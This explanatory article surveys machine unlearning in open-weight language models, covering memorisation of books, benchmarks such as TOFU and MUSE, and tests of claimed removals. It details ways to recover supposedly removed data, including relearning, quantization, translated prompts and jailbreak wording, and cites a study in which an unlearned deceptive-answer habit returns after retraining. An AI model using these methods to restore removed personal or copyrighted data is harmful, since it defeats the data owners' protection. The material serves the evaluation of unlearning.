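# Open-weight models and the removal of data after publication

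## What does it mean to publish a model's weights and to remove data from a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned from its data. Most current models have billions of weights. The weights and the architecture (the plan that fixes how the numbers combine) are enough to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months.

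The download is a folder of large files containing the weights. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, called full precision in this literature. Many users round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Smaller files give the architecture and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The training data is usually missing. The provider, the organisation that trained and published the model, can also release the data, the training code and documentation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the benefits of openness depend on how much of this the provider shares. Without the training data, an outsider who wants to check whether a document has been removed from the model often cannot tell from the release whether the model was ever trained on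 it.

A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. API users see the model's answers and whatever else the provider chooses to return. Someone who has downloaded the weights can read every number in them, compute the exact probability the model gives to any sentence, inspect the intermediate values as it runs, and train it further. They can do all of this offline, without the provider's knowledge.

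### How training data stays in the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that each next token in a passage becomes slightly more probable. Most passages have only a small effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of similar passages. Some have enough effect that the model can reproduce them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extraction from memorisation. Extraction means getting a model to output its training text. Memorisation is broader and covers any case in which someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way.

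Their test took passages of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reach only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted when the probability was at least 0.1%. They ran the same procedure on a novel published after the model's training had ended to see whether chance could produce such values. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a billion.

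In tests of 14 open-weight models on 200 books, most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were large exceptions. About 91% of the first Harry Potter novel lies within continuations that Llama 3.1 70B produces with a probability of at least 1%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure is below 0.4%. Llama regenerated the whole Harry Potter novel almost word for word from its first few words, with the researchers inserting a chapter heading wherever the output would otherwise have ended. Yet the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from Books3, the pirated collection that contained these books. Such an average does not show how much of a particular work a model has memorised, so a claim that an item has been removed needs to be tested on that item.

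Data can also persist as facts, which a model may state in words that no training document used. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) gives a small example with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The researchers used an editing technique to change the model's answer to a question about the US president's last name. The model then gave the new name when asked that question, and its answer to an unrelated question did not change. But it still gave the old name in response to a related question, so the edit had not fully removed the fact.

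Every weight in a model takes part in processing many different inputs, so a provider cannot look up the weights that hold one record and set them to zero, as it could delete a record stored at a known address in a database. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied this by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, with extra passages added to the data of one copy. They then overwrote the internal values that the opening words of a memorised passage had produced, and found that only some of the later words changed. The model produced the others much as it would continue any text, which means that part of what looks like stored text comes from general language ability.

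In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times each, and then switched off the neurons that seemed responsible for the repeated ones. When the repeated text contained strings of random tokens, one of their two methods removed it with little damage to the model. Ordinary stories were harder to remove, and trying to remove them did more damage to the model's performance on other text. Personal records and books look more like the ordinary stories than the random strings.

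The evidence on whether memorisation is localised is mixed. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found memorised paragraphs spread over several layers, but with a recognisable pattern that was strongest in the lower layers. Retraining only the weights that showed this pattern could make the model unlearn the paragraphs. Memorisation can be extremely concentrated in image generators. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced 28 memorised prompts to a single neuron each, although two neurons were each involved in several memorised prompts. Memorisation is therefore localised to some degree, more in some models than in others, and a provider may be able to target the weights involved. But nobody has shown a way to remove one record of ordinary prose from a language model and leave everything else unchanged.

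### What removal means

People request removal for three main reasons. A person may ask a provider to erase their personal data, a right that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation grants with exceptions. A copyright holder may object that the model contains or reproduces a protected work. Or the training data may turn out to include material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse. How far the law covers the weights as well as the training data is disputed.

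Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The data to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the training data, whose effect should stay, is the retain set. An unlearned model is compared with the retrained reference, a model trained from the start on the retain set alone. When asked about a person whose record is in the forget set, the retrained reference guesses, as it would about anyone missing from its training data. The unlearned model should guess in the same way, so a model that gives no answer or produces nonsense does not meet the standard.

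The most direct way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data and publish the result. This is called exact unlearning, and it guarantees removal because data that was never in the training run cannot have shaped the weights. It is also expensive, often prohibitively so for a large model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes schemes that keep the guarantee with less retraining, but the provider has to organise the original training around them, so they cannot be added to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, usually with a short round of further training, to try to produce a model close to the one that retraining would have produced. Almost all the methods that providers could afford to use on large language models are approximate.

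Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal, which takes the influence of the data out of the weights, from suppression, which stops the model from showing information that its weights still hold. They judge that most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression, whatever their names suggest. The simplest form of suppression is an output filter, software outside the model that blocks or edits its answers. A filter can work tolerably well when the model is behind an API, but anyone running a model from published weights can leave it out. Further training can instead build the suppression into the weights, so that it is included in the download, but the weights still hold the suppressed information.

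Even a model retrained without a particular phone number may produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Promising that "the data is not in the model" is therefore different from promising that "the model will never output this", and a provider can keep either promise without keeping the other.

### The usual method

Most approximate methods train the model on two goals at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the common objective in a form equivalent to this:

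minimise over θ: L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The forgetting loss, L_forget, is an average over the forget set and penalises the model for still fitting that text. The retaining loss, L_retain, is an average over the retain set and rises when the model gets worse on that data. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. A large α protects the model's general ability but weakens the forgetting.

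The oldest choice for the forgetting loss is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by moving the weights in the direction that makes the correct next token in the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so it keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped producing the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent alone soon reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers into gibberish.

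They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a fix. For each text in the forget set, NPO compares the probability p that the current model gives it with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it. The loss is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive number that the provider chooses. As p becomes small relative to p₀, the loss and its gradient approach zero, so text that the model has already forgotten has little further effect on the weights. As β approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In their tests, NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half of a dataset, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of it.

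Both losses measure how probable certain text is, not whether the information has left the weights. A model can give an answer a lower probability while keeping most of the information that produced it. It can therefore score well whether the information was removed or only suppressed, so the field needs separate tests to distinguish the two.

### Two test collections

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from two public collections. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. GPT-4 invented the authors and wrote the pairs. Researchers train a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The collection is also small enough that researchers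 can produce the retrained reference, which is the same starting model trained only on the remaining authors.

One of TOFU's measures compares the probability a model gives to a paraphrased correct answer with the probabilities it gives to several wrong ones. This detects a model that avoids the sentence it was taught but still favours the correct answer. Other questions test how much unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge of the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried unlearned effectively. TOFU's controlled design sacrifices some realism, because the model learns about the invented authors in a short final round of training, whereas a model usually learns a real person's details during the main run, among trillions of other tokens. TOFU is still widely used, and *ICCU* (2026), for instance, tests a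 newer method on it.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of real text, one of BBC news articles and one built on the Harry Potter novels. In the second, the books are the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia are the retain set, so the model should lose the novels but still be able to explain what a spell is. Three of the six criteria reflect the data owner's interests: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three reflect the interests of the provider, who wants the model to stay useful and to cope with large removals and repeated ones.

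The third criterion relies on membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. A model fails if it still predicts the forgotten text unusually well, because the unlearning was too weak. It also fails if it predicts that text worse than comparable text it has never seen, because the unlearning went too far and the unusually poor prediction reveals that the text was once in the training data. Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues ran on models with seven billion weights reduced recitation and factual answers to some degree, but only one of the eight avoided severe leakage of membership.

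### Checking a removal and enforcing it

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI can upload a corrected version of that model and take down the old files, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that released weights "cannot be recalled".

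Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders more power to check whether data has been removed, although it takes away the provider's power to enforce the removal. When a company says it has removed someone's data from a model behind an API, users can question the model, but its replies may look the same whether the company retrained the model, adjusted it or put a filter in front of it. People who have the weights of both the old and new versions can compare them number by number, measure how probable the disputed text still is, and train the new version a little further to see whether any of the removed data reappears.

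## What can outsiders test once they hold the weights?

The tests an outsider can run depend on what the provider makes available. In the table, each level of access also allows the tests in the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Asking about the data in other words or languages; sampling many continuations of a passage; putting a forgotten name into an unrelated question | A filter and a real removal can produce the same answers |
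| Token probabilities | Computing the exact probability of a passage; comparing correct answers with wrong ones; membership inference | The weights may hold information that the model gives a low probability |
| The weights | Reading internal values; relearning tests | Fast recovery means little without a comparison model |
| The weights of both versions | Running every test on both; measuring which weights changed and by how much | A large change can be damage rather than removal |

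Outsiders can sometimes detect suppression from a model's text answers alone. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) put single words from the forget set into questions on other subjects. Unlearned models tended to answer these questions incorrectly, which a model that had never seen the forget set would not be expected to do. They argue that unlearning trains the model to produce disrupted internal values when the forgotten words appear, whatever the rest of the question is about. But the absence of these errors proves little, because adding random noise during unlearning made the models much more reliable on such questions while leaving their forgetting scores about the same.

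### The probability of a passage

Token probabilities allow a much finer test, the one that Cooper and colleagues used on books. The tester feeds the model a passage of 100 tokens, always adding the real next token, whatever the model would have preferred to write, and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the last 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each of the 50 token probabilities is 0.986, p is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49, so the model would write the passage word for word in about half of all attempts. If each is 0.832, p is only about 0.0001. Someone who sees only text would then need about 10,000 sampled answers, on average, for the passage to appear once, and would still have a 37% chance of missing it after 10,000. Someone with the weights can get all 50 probabilities from a single pass of the 100 tokens through the model and multiply them to find p.

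This matters when a provider claims to have removed a passage. If unlearning lowers the probability that the model produces it from one half to 0.0001, a user who asks a hundred times will almost certainly conclude that the passage is gone. But 0.0001 is still far too high for prose the model was never trained on. In the later novel that Cooper and colleagues used as a control, none of the author's own prose reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

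Their main experiment moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They used overlapping passages because outsiders seldom know how the training run split the text. The share of a book that they could extract depends on the minimum probability a continuation needs to count as extracted. The 91% figure for Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter novel uses a minimum of 1%. It rises to about 96% with a minimum of 0.1%, and falls to 75% at 10% and 43% at 50%.

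They extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts and almost 80% with 800-token prompts, so a removal that passes a test with short prompts may fail with longer ones. Their calculation also considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting for generating text. If a correct token ranks 41st, the calculated probability of the whole passage is therefore zero. This limit works for estimating what a user is likely to see, but someone checking a removal would do better to use the full list of probabilities, because with the limit a passage can appear erased when its tokens have only moved slightly down the ranking.

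A high probability shows that a model has memorised a text, but not which source the text came from. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model gave high probabilities to four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible, which probably appeared in many other places in the training data. If a provider removed the book and the model still gave these lines high probabilities, the removal would not necessarily have failed.

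Extraction tests also cover only exact wording, so testers need to find out what a model knows as well as what it can recite.

### The "Who's Harry Potter?" model

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two researchers at Microsoft, tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B, a chat model, and published the result so that others could look for anything left behind. Meta had used 184,000 GPU-hours to train the original model, and the removal took about one GPU-hour. The researchers decided against simply training the model to avoid the text of the books because most words in a novel are ordinary English. Penalising the last word of "my name is Harry", for example, could make the model unlearn what "my name is" means.

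They instead estimated what a model that had never read the books would write next, and trained the model to write that. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books along with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and the original model made its predictions on the rewritten text. Eldan and Russinovich also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, noted which next tokens this copy favoured more strongly, and marked those tokens down:

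v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. The original model's scores come from the rewritten text, and the reinforced copy's scores come from the real text. The number α, set at 5, controls how strongly the formula lowers the scores of tokens specific to the books. The model was then trained to predict, after the real text, the token with the highest generic score.

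"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" describes an attempt to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The researchers used GPT-4 to help compile 300 prompts that invite a continuation from the books, then scored how much familiarity with the books the model's answers showed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" after the words "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and no score on seven general benchmarks dropped by more than three percentage points. A few traces remained, such as a mention of Hogwarts when the model was asked for famous fictional schools. The researchers warned that other methods, such as examining token probabilities, might find knowledge their prompts had missed. They put the weights online and encouraged others to challenge the model.

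In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It scored 77% lower than the original model on a measure of familiarity with the books. Its score stayed lower when they translated the prompts, used wording known to get around safety training, or placed a summary of the books before the question, although some of these changes brought part of the score back. On trivia questions, however, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when the answers were short, and only a little worse when there were two options. The researchers suspected that the familiarity measure favored the unlearning method, because it gives higher scores to text full of Harry Potter terms, which the training had taught the model to avoid.

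Tests also showed that unlearning had reduced the model's knowledge of English mythology and of the production of the Harry Potter films, which retraining without the novels should not have affected.

The effect of changing the language is less clear. Lynch and colleagues found that Spanish and Russian prompts lowered the scores of both models and that the unlearned one still scored lower, though Llama 2 was too weak in those languages for a firm conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), which also tested Harry Potter unlearning, reports that simple questions in Russian easily recovered the facts. The results may differ because Lynch and colleagues scored continuations of a text, whereas the Russian questions asked directly who a character was. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another outside test of the model, calls the removal "harder than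 reported" in its subtitle.

The outside tests refute the broader claim that the model could no longer recall Harry Potter content. They don't show how much of the surviving knowledge came from the novels themselves. Many of the trivia answers are probably also on Wikipedia, and a Llama 2 trained without the novels might have known them, but nobody had such a model for comparison. Outsiders could run these tests only because Eldan and Russinovich had published the weights.

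### Reading internal values and comparing versions

For every token a model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a factor learned from examples and adds up the results to predict, for instance, which of two answers is correct. Lynch and colleagues trained probes on easy Harry Potter questions and found that the probes predicted the correct answers as accurately from the unlearned model's activations as from the original's.

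A probe that finds the answer is good evidence that the model still represents it, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence of removal, because the weights can hold information that does not show up in the activations for a particular question. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of representation misdirection (RMU), an unlearning method that pushes the activations for forgotten text towards a random pattern. Probes do poorly on models unlearned this way, yet suitable prompts can still extract the supposedly removed information. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment on hazardous knowledge in which adjusting the activations as the model ran restored its earlier accuracy without changing any weights.

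A tester who has a model's weights from before and after unlearning can pass the same text through both versions and compare the activations. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured whether activations still varied along the same main directions after unlearning, how far they had shifted, and whether the two models still grouped the same inputs together. After a single removal request, accuracy on the forget set had fallen but the activations were largely unchanged. The researchers argue that a small change near the model's final layer can greatly alter its answers while the earlier layers process the text much as before.

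Comparing the old and new weights is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. The obvious measure is the total distance between them, which random damage can make arbitrarily large. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) looked at which weights had changed, rating each by its size and by how much more active its input is on forgotten text than on retained text. Their score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter mostly for the forgotten text and low when they fall on weights that matter for everything else. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and how much the models later recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for plain distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The score separates targeted edits from diffuse ones well but ranks the diffuse ones poorly, and the common training-based methods all make diffuse changes.

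### Relearning tests

People often relearn something faster than they first learned it, even if they could recall none of it beforehand. A relearning test checks for the same effect in a model. *Lost but not erased* (2026) gives an example from speech recognition, in which "adoptee" models learned German and then lost it while learning another language. When trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only the later language. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had started with a third language, so having learned two languages does not by itself explain the advantage.

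Outsiders can test a removal by briefly training the unlearned model and measuring how much of the forget set comes back. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that this recovered substantially more than prompts did. The test needs a control because almost any capable model improves on a subject when trained on it. The right control is the retrained reference, given exactly the same further training.

Chen and colleagues ran such a controlled test on TOFU's invented authors, using a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can produce the rest of an answer from a short opening. The table shows the average over three sizes of forget set. The last row is their own method, which sets selected weights to zero.

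| Model | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on forgotten data | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Pruning, strongest setting | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

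Before the further training, the RMU model looked fairly close to the reference. After training on both retained data and the forgotten answers, its extraction strength was about ten times the reference's. The gradient ascent model recovered more from the retained data than from the forgotten answers. Its general usefulness rose from 0.199 to 0.598 in the same training, which suggests that the removal had damaged its general ability to answer and the training repaired it.

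### Does retraining just teach the facts again?

A provider could object, with some justification, that the simplest relearning tests teach the model what they are testing for. A model trained on a person's address will learn it whether or not the old copy survived in the weights. Lynch and colleagues, for example, trained the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the books, which brought its familiarity score close to the original Llama 2's, but those sentences contained some of the names and events that count toward the score.

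In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the retrained reference received the same further training on the forgotten data, but its score rose only from 0.064 to 0.081, so the training was too short to teach much.

Deeb and Roger had found another answer in 2024, which was to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 does not help anyone guess the year of an unrelated treaty. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. If the weights no longer held those 157 facts, the retraining should not have helped the model recall them.

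They reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's main training run, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. With RMU, accuracy on the historical dates returned to a high level after retraining even when the unlearning had been strong enough to ruin much of the model's other knowledge.

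The researchers checked the test on a model that lacked the information and on one that still held it. The first model had never seen a set of randomly invented birthdays. They trained it on most of them and tested it on the rest. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so learning some birthdays barely helped it guess the others. To make a model that certainly still held the information, they taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them while changing only the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

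The result was weaker when a model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training and then unlearned them in the ordinary way, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added this late are learned only superficially and are easier to remove. If so, success on TOFU, which also teaches models about invented authors in a short final round, may overstate how well a method would remove a real person's details.

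Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without rewarding them for predicting the right move when the king was in check. When they added this training later, the models needed less than 1% of the data that a fresh model needs to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. The models had picked up most of what they needed from the rest of chess. A model can therefore learn something very quickly even if it was never trained on it before, so a tester who uses a less capable model as the control for an unlearned one could mistake ordinary learning for recovery.

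Marosi and Antal also created an equally difficult rule by shuffling the move labels. A fresh model needed about the same amount of data to learn either rule, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much for the shuffled rule as for the real one. The chess models' head start therefore came from their knowledge of chess rather than a general ability to learn quickly, so a fair control must match the unlearned model's knowledge of the surrounding subject.

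An outsider will rarely have a reference model retrained without the disputed records, because only the provider could have made one. As a rough substitute, the tester can copy Deeb and Roger's birthday check by retraining the open-weight model on some of the disputed records, seeing whether the others come back, and then doing the same with invented records of the same kind. If only the real ones return, the weights probably still held them. This works for dates or addresses, but not for something like an author's style, which cannot be split into independent facts.

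### Recovery from unrelated training

People who download a model often train it further for their own purposes, such as answering customers or summarising reports, and this can unintentionally restore removed information. Xu and colleagues compared equal amounts of three kinds of training data. The forget set restored the lost performance fastest, while retained and unrelated data restored it more slowly. In one test, a form of gradient ascent that also kept the model close to its original outputs had lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. Training on the forget set for a single pass raised it back to about 77%.

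The form of the new text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless texts on the same topic as the forgotten ones with others built from similar sentences. In one test with gradient ascent, the same-topic texts restored nothing even after many steps, while the texts with similar sentences restored the forgotten keywords after a few. A tester who tries only same-topic texts could therefore wrongly conclude that the removal is secure. A company that trains a model on customer records laid out like the removed ones might also restore the removed records by accident.

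Unlearning methods also differ in the kind of further training they withstand. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that push the model's outputs away from the forgotten text, such as NPO, generally hold up better against training on related data, while those that scramble activations, such as RMU, hold up better against training on unrelated data. A provider can therefore make either kind of method look good by reporting only the test that favors it.

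Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether relearning can reverse the forgetting and whether the model's other abilities also collapsed. A single removal request usually caused mild forgetting that was easy to reverse. Long series of up to 100 requests could damage a model so badly that relearning no longer restored it. Providers want the model to lose the forget set permanently and keep everything else intact, and the researchers found only one case that seemed to meet this goal.

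### Defences against relearning

Work on defences has grown quickly in 2026, partly because there is now a plausible explanation of why relearning is so fast. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split a model's activations into directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many kinds of text share them. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their approximation for the share of a change that relearning undoes is:

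recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, the formula predicts that it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues propose a defence that aims the unlearning at these low-variance directions.

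They tested their defence with Deeb and Roger's method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy. One existing unlearning method reduced accuracy to 27.3%, but relearning raised it back to 55.8%. When they combined that method with their defence and an earlier technique that filters the main directions out of each training update, accuracy after relearning was only 31.6%, and the model's general knowledge was almost unaffected. Most of the gain depended on the combination, since accuracy still returned to 52% when they added only their defence to the unlearning method.

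Other defences also change the training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes sharpness-aware unlearning, which looks for weights at which the forgetting survives even the worst small change to them, so that a little further training does not undo it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each table of weights as a whole rather than number by number. After training on a tenth of the forget set, a model unlearned with its version of NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the forget set. Most defences face a less strict comparison. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, reports that its method kept far more of the forgetting than plain NPO did after the same relearning, which shows an improvement but not how near the model came to real removal. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) likewise compares unlearned models with and without an extra training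 stage. The stage reduced how much the models recovered when trained on either the removed data or ordinary instructions that did not contain it, and it made them better at learning an unrelated new task.

Some unlearned models appear to resist relearning only because unlearning damaged them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for relearning. Versions that still worked well on other text regained much of the forgotten knowledge, with accuracy rising by 27 percentage points for RMU. Some versions recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Chen and colleagues' pruning method shows a milder form of this trade-off. Its strongest setting came closest to the retrained reference in the relearning test, but scored only 0.384 for general usefulness, compared with the reference's 0.596. A gentler setting raised usefulness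 to 0.494 but allowed about twice as much recovery.

Hardening may also delay relearning only briefly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested weights in the form an open-weight provider would publish. The model had unlearned a habit of deceptive answers rather than a set of facts. After retraining on ten examples of the old behaviour, the hardened model showed it in only 2% to 3% of test answers, but after 25 examples it did so in 88%.

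A defence can also fail when a tester tries more retraining settings than its designers did. Deeb and Roger examined a model that its makers had hardened against retraining by adding noise to its internal representations of harmful material. They tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and recovered accuracy as high as they got by retraining the original model. A provider cannot limit how many settings people try on a downloaded model.

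## Why can rounding the weights bring back what was removed?

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, doesn't require someone to choose training data and train the model, as a relearning test does. People who download a model routinely quantize it for reasons unrelated to removed data, such as shrinking Llama 3.1 70B from about 140 gigabytes to about 35 by rounding it to 4 bits. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits could bring back most of what it seemed to have forgotten. They argued that unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding wipes out the change. Work from December 2026 confirms the effect but traces much of it to a fault in the software that researchers use for unlearning.

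### The arithmetic

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few levels. Zhang and colleagues use this formula:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. The step Δ is the distance between neighbouring levels. Quantization software usually splits the weights into groups, often of 64 or 128, and calculates a separate step for each group.

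The paper's example sets the largest weight at 200, far bigger than real weights, to keep the arithmetic simple. The step between rounded values is then 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128, or about 1.56, at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 43. At 4 bits both numbers round to 50, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, 40 rounds to about 40.6 and 43 to 43.75, so the change remains. If the change disappears for nearly all the weights, rounding the unlearned model gives almost the same result as rounding the original, which still holds the text.

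Unlearning is designed to change the weights only slightly. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the common unlearning benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate 30 times higher. The retaining loss also keeps the model close to where it started.

### The 2024 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with each of two retaining losses, making six methods in all. One retaining loss (GDR) is ordinary training on the retain set. The other (KLR) penalises the model when its predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's. They applied all six methods to the news and Harry Potter collections in MUSE, then rounded the weights of the resulting models.

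The table shows the results of gradient ascent plus KLR on the Harry Potter books. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 a perfect match. The two knowledge scores measure how well it answers questions about the novels and about the fan encyclopedia. The membership score should be close to zero.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge of the novels | Membership | Retained knowledge |
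|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4 bits | 85.3 | 36.8 | −60.1 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 15.1 | −40.8 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 12.4 | 10.1 | −37.9 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 75.6 | 34.6 | −60.0 | 51.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Retrained reference, 4 bits | 13.6 | 24.1 | −3.2 | 62.0 |

Before rounding, the unlearned model reproduced slightly less of the novels' text than the retrained reference model did. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. At 4 bits, all four of the unlearned model's scores came close to those of the original model at 4 bits. Its score for retained knowledge rose from 33.7 to 51.3, although rounding normally makes a model worse. Rounding to 4 bits had undone both the forgetting and the damage from unlearning. The reference model's verbatim score hardly changed, as expected for a model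 never trained on the novels.

The paper reports that, in full precision, unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and that at 4 bits they kept 83%. These averages cover only the four methods with a retaining loss. The two percentages appear to have different baselines. For the model in the table, the paper gives 13% before rounding, which is 13.0 divided by the original's 99.8, and 89% afterwards, which is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original's score at 4 bits. Averaging the verbatim and knowledge scores for the four methods in the same way gives about 23% and 86%, close to the published figures. If the full-precision original is the baseline for both, the second average falls to about 62%. The 4-bit baseline is better for judging whether rounding cancelled the unlearning, because it allows for the damage that rounding does to any model. The 62% figure better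 indicates how much of the original's ability to recite the books a user gets back.

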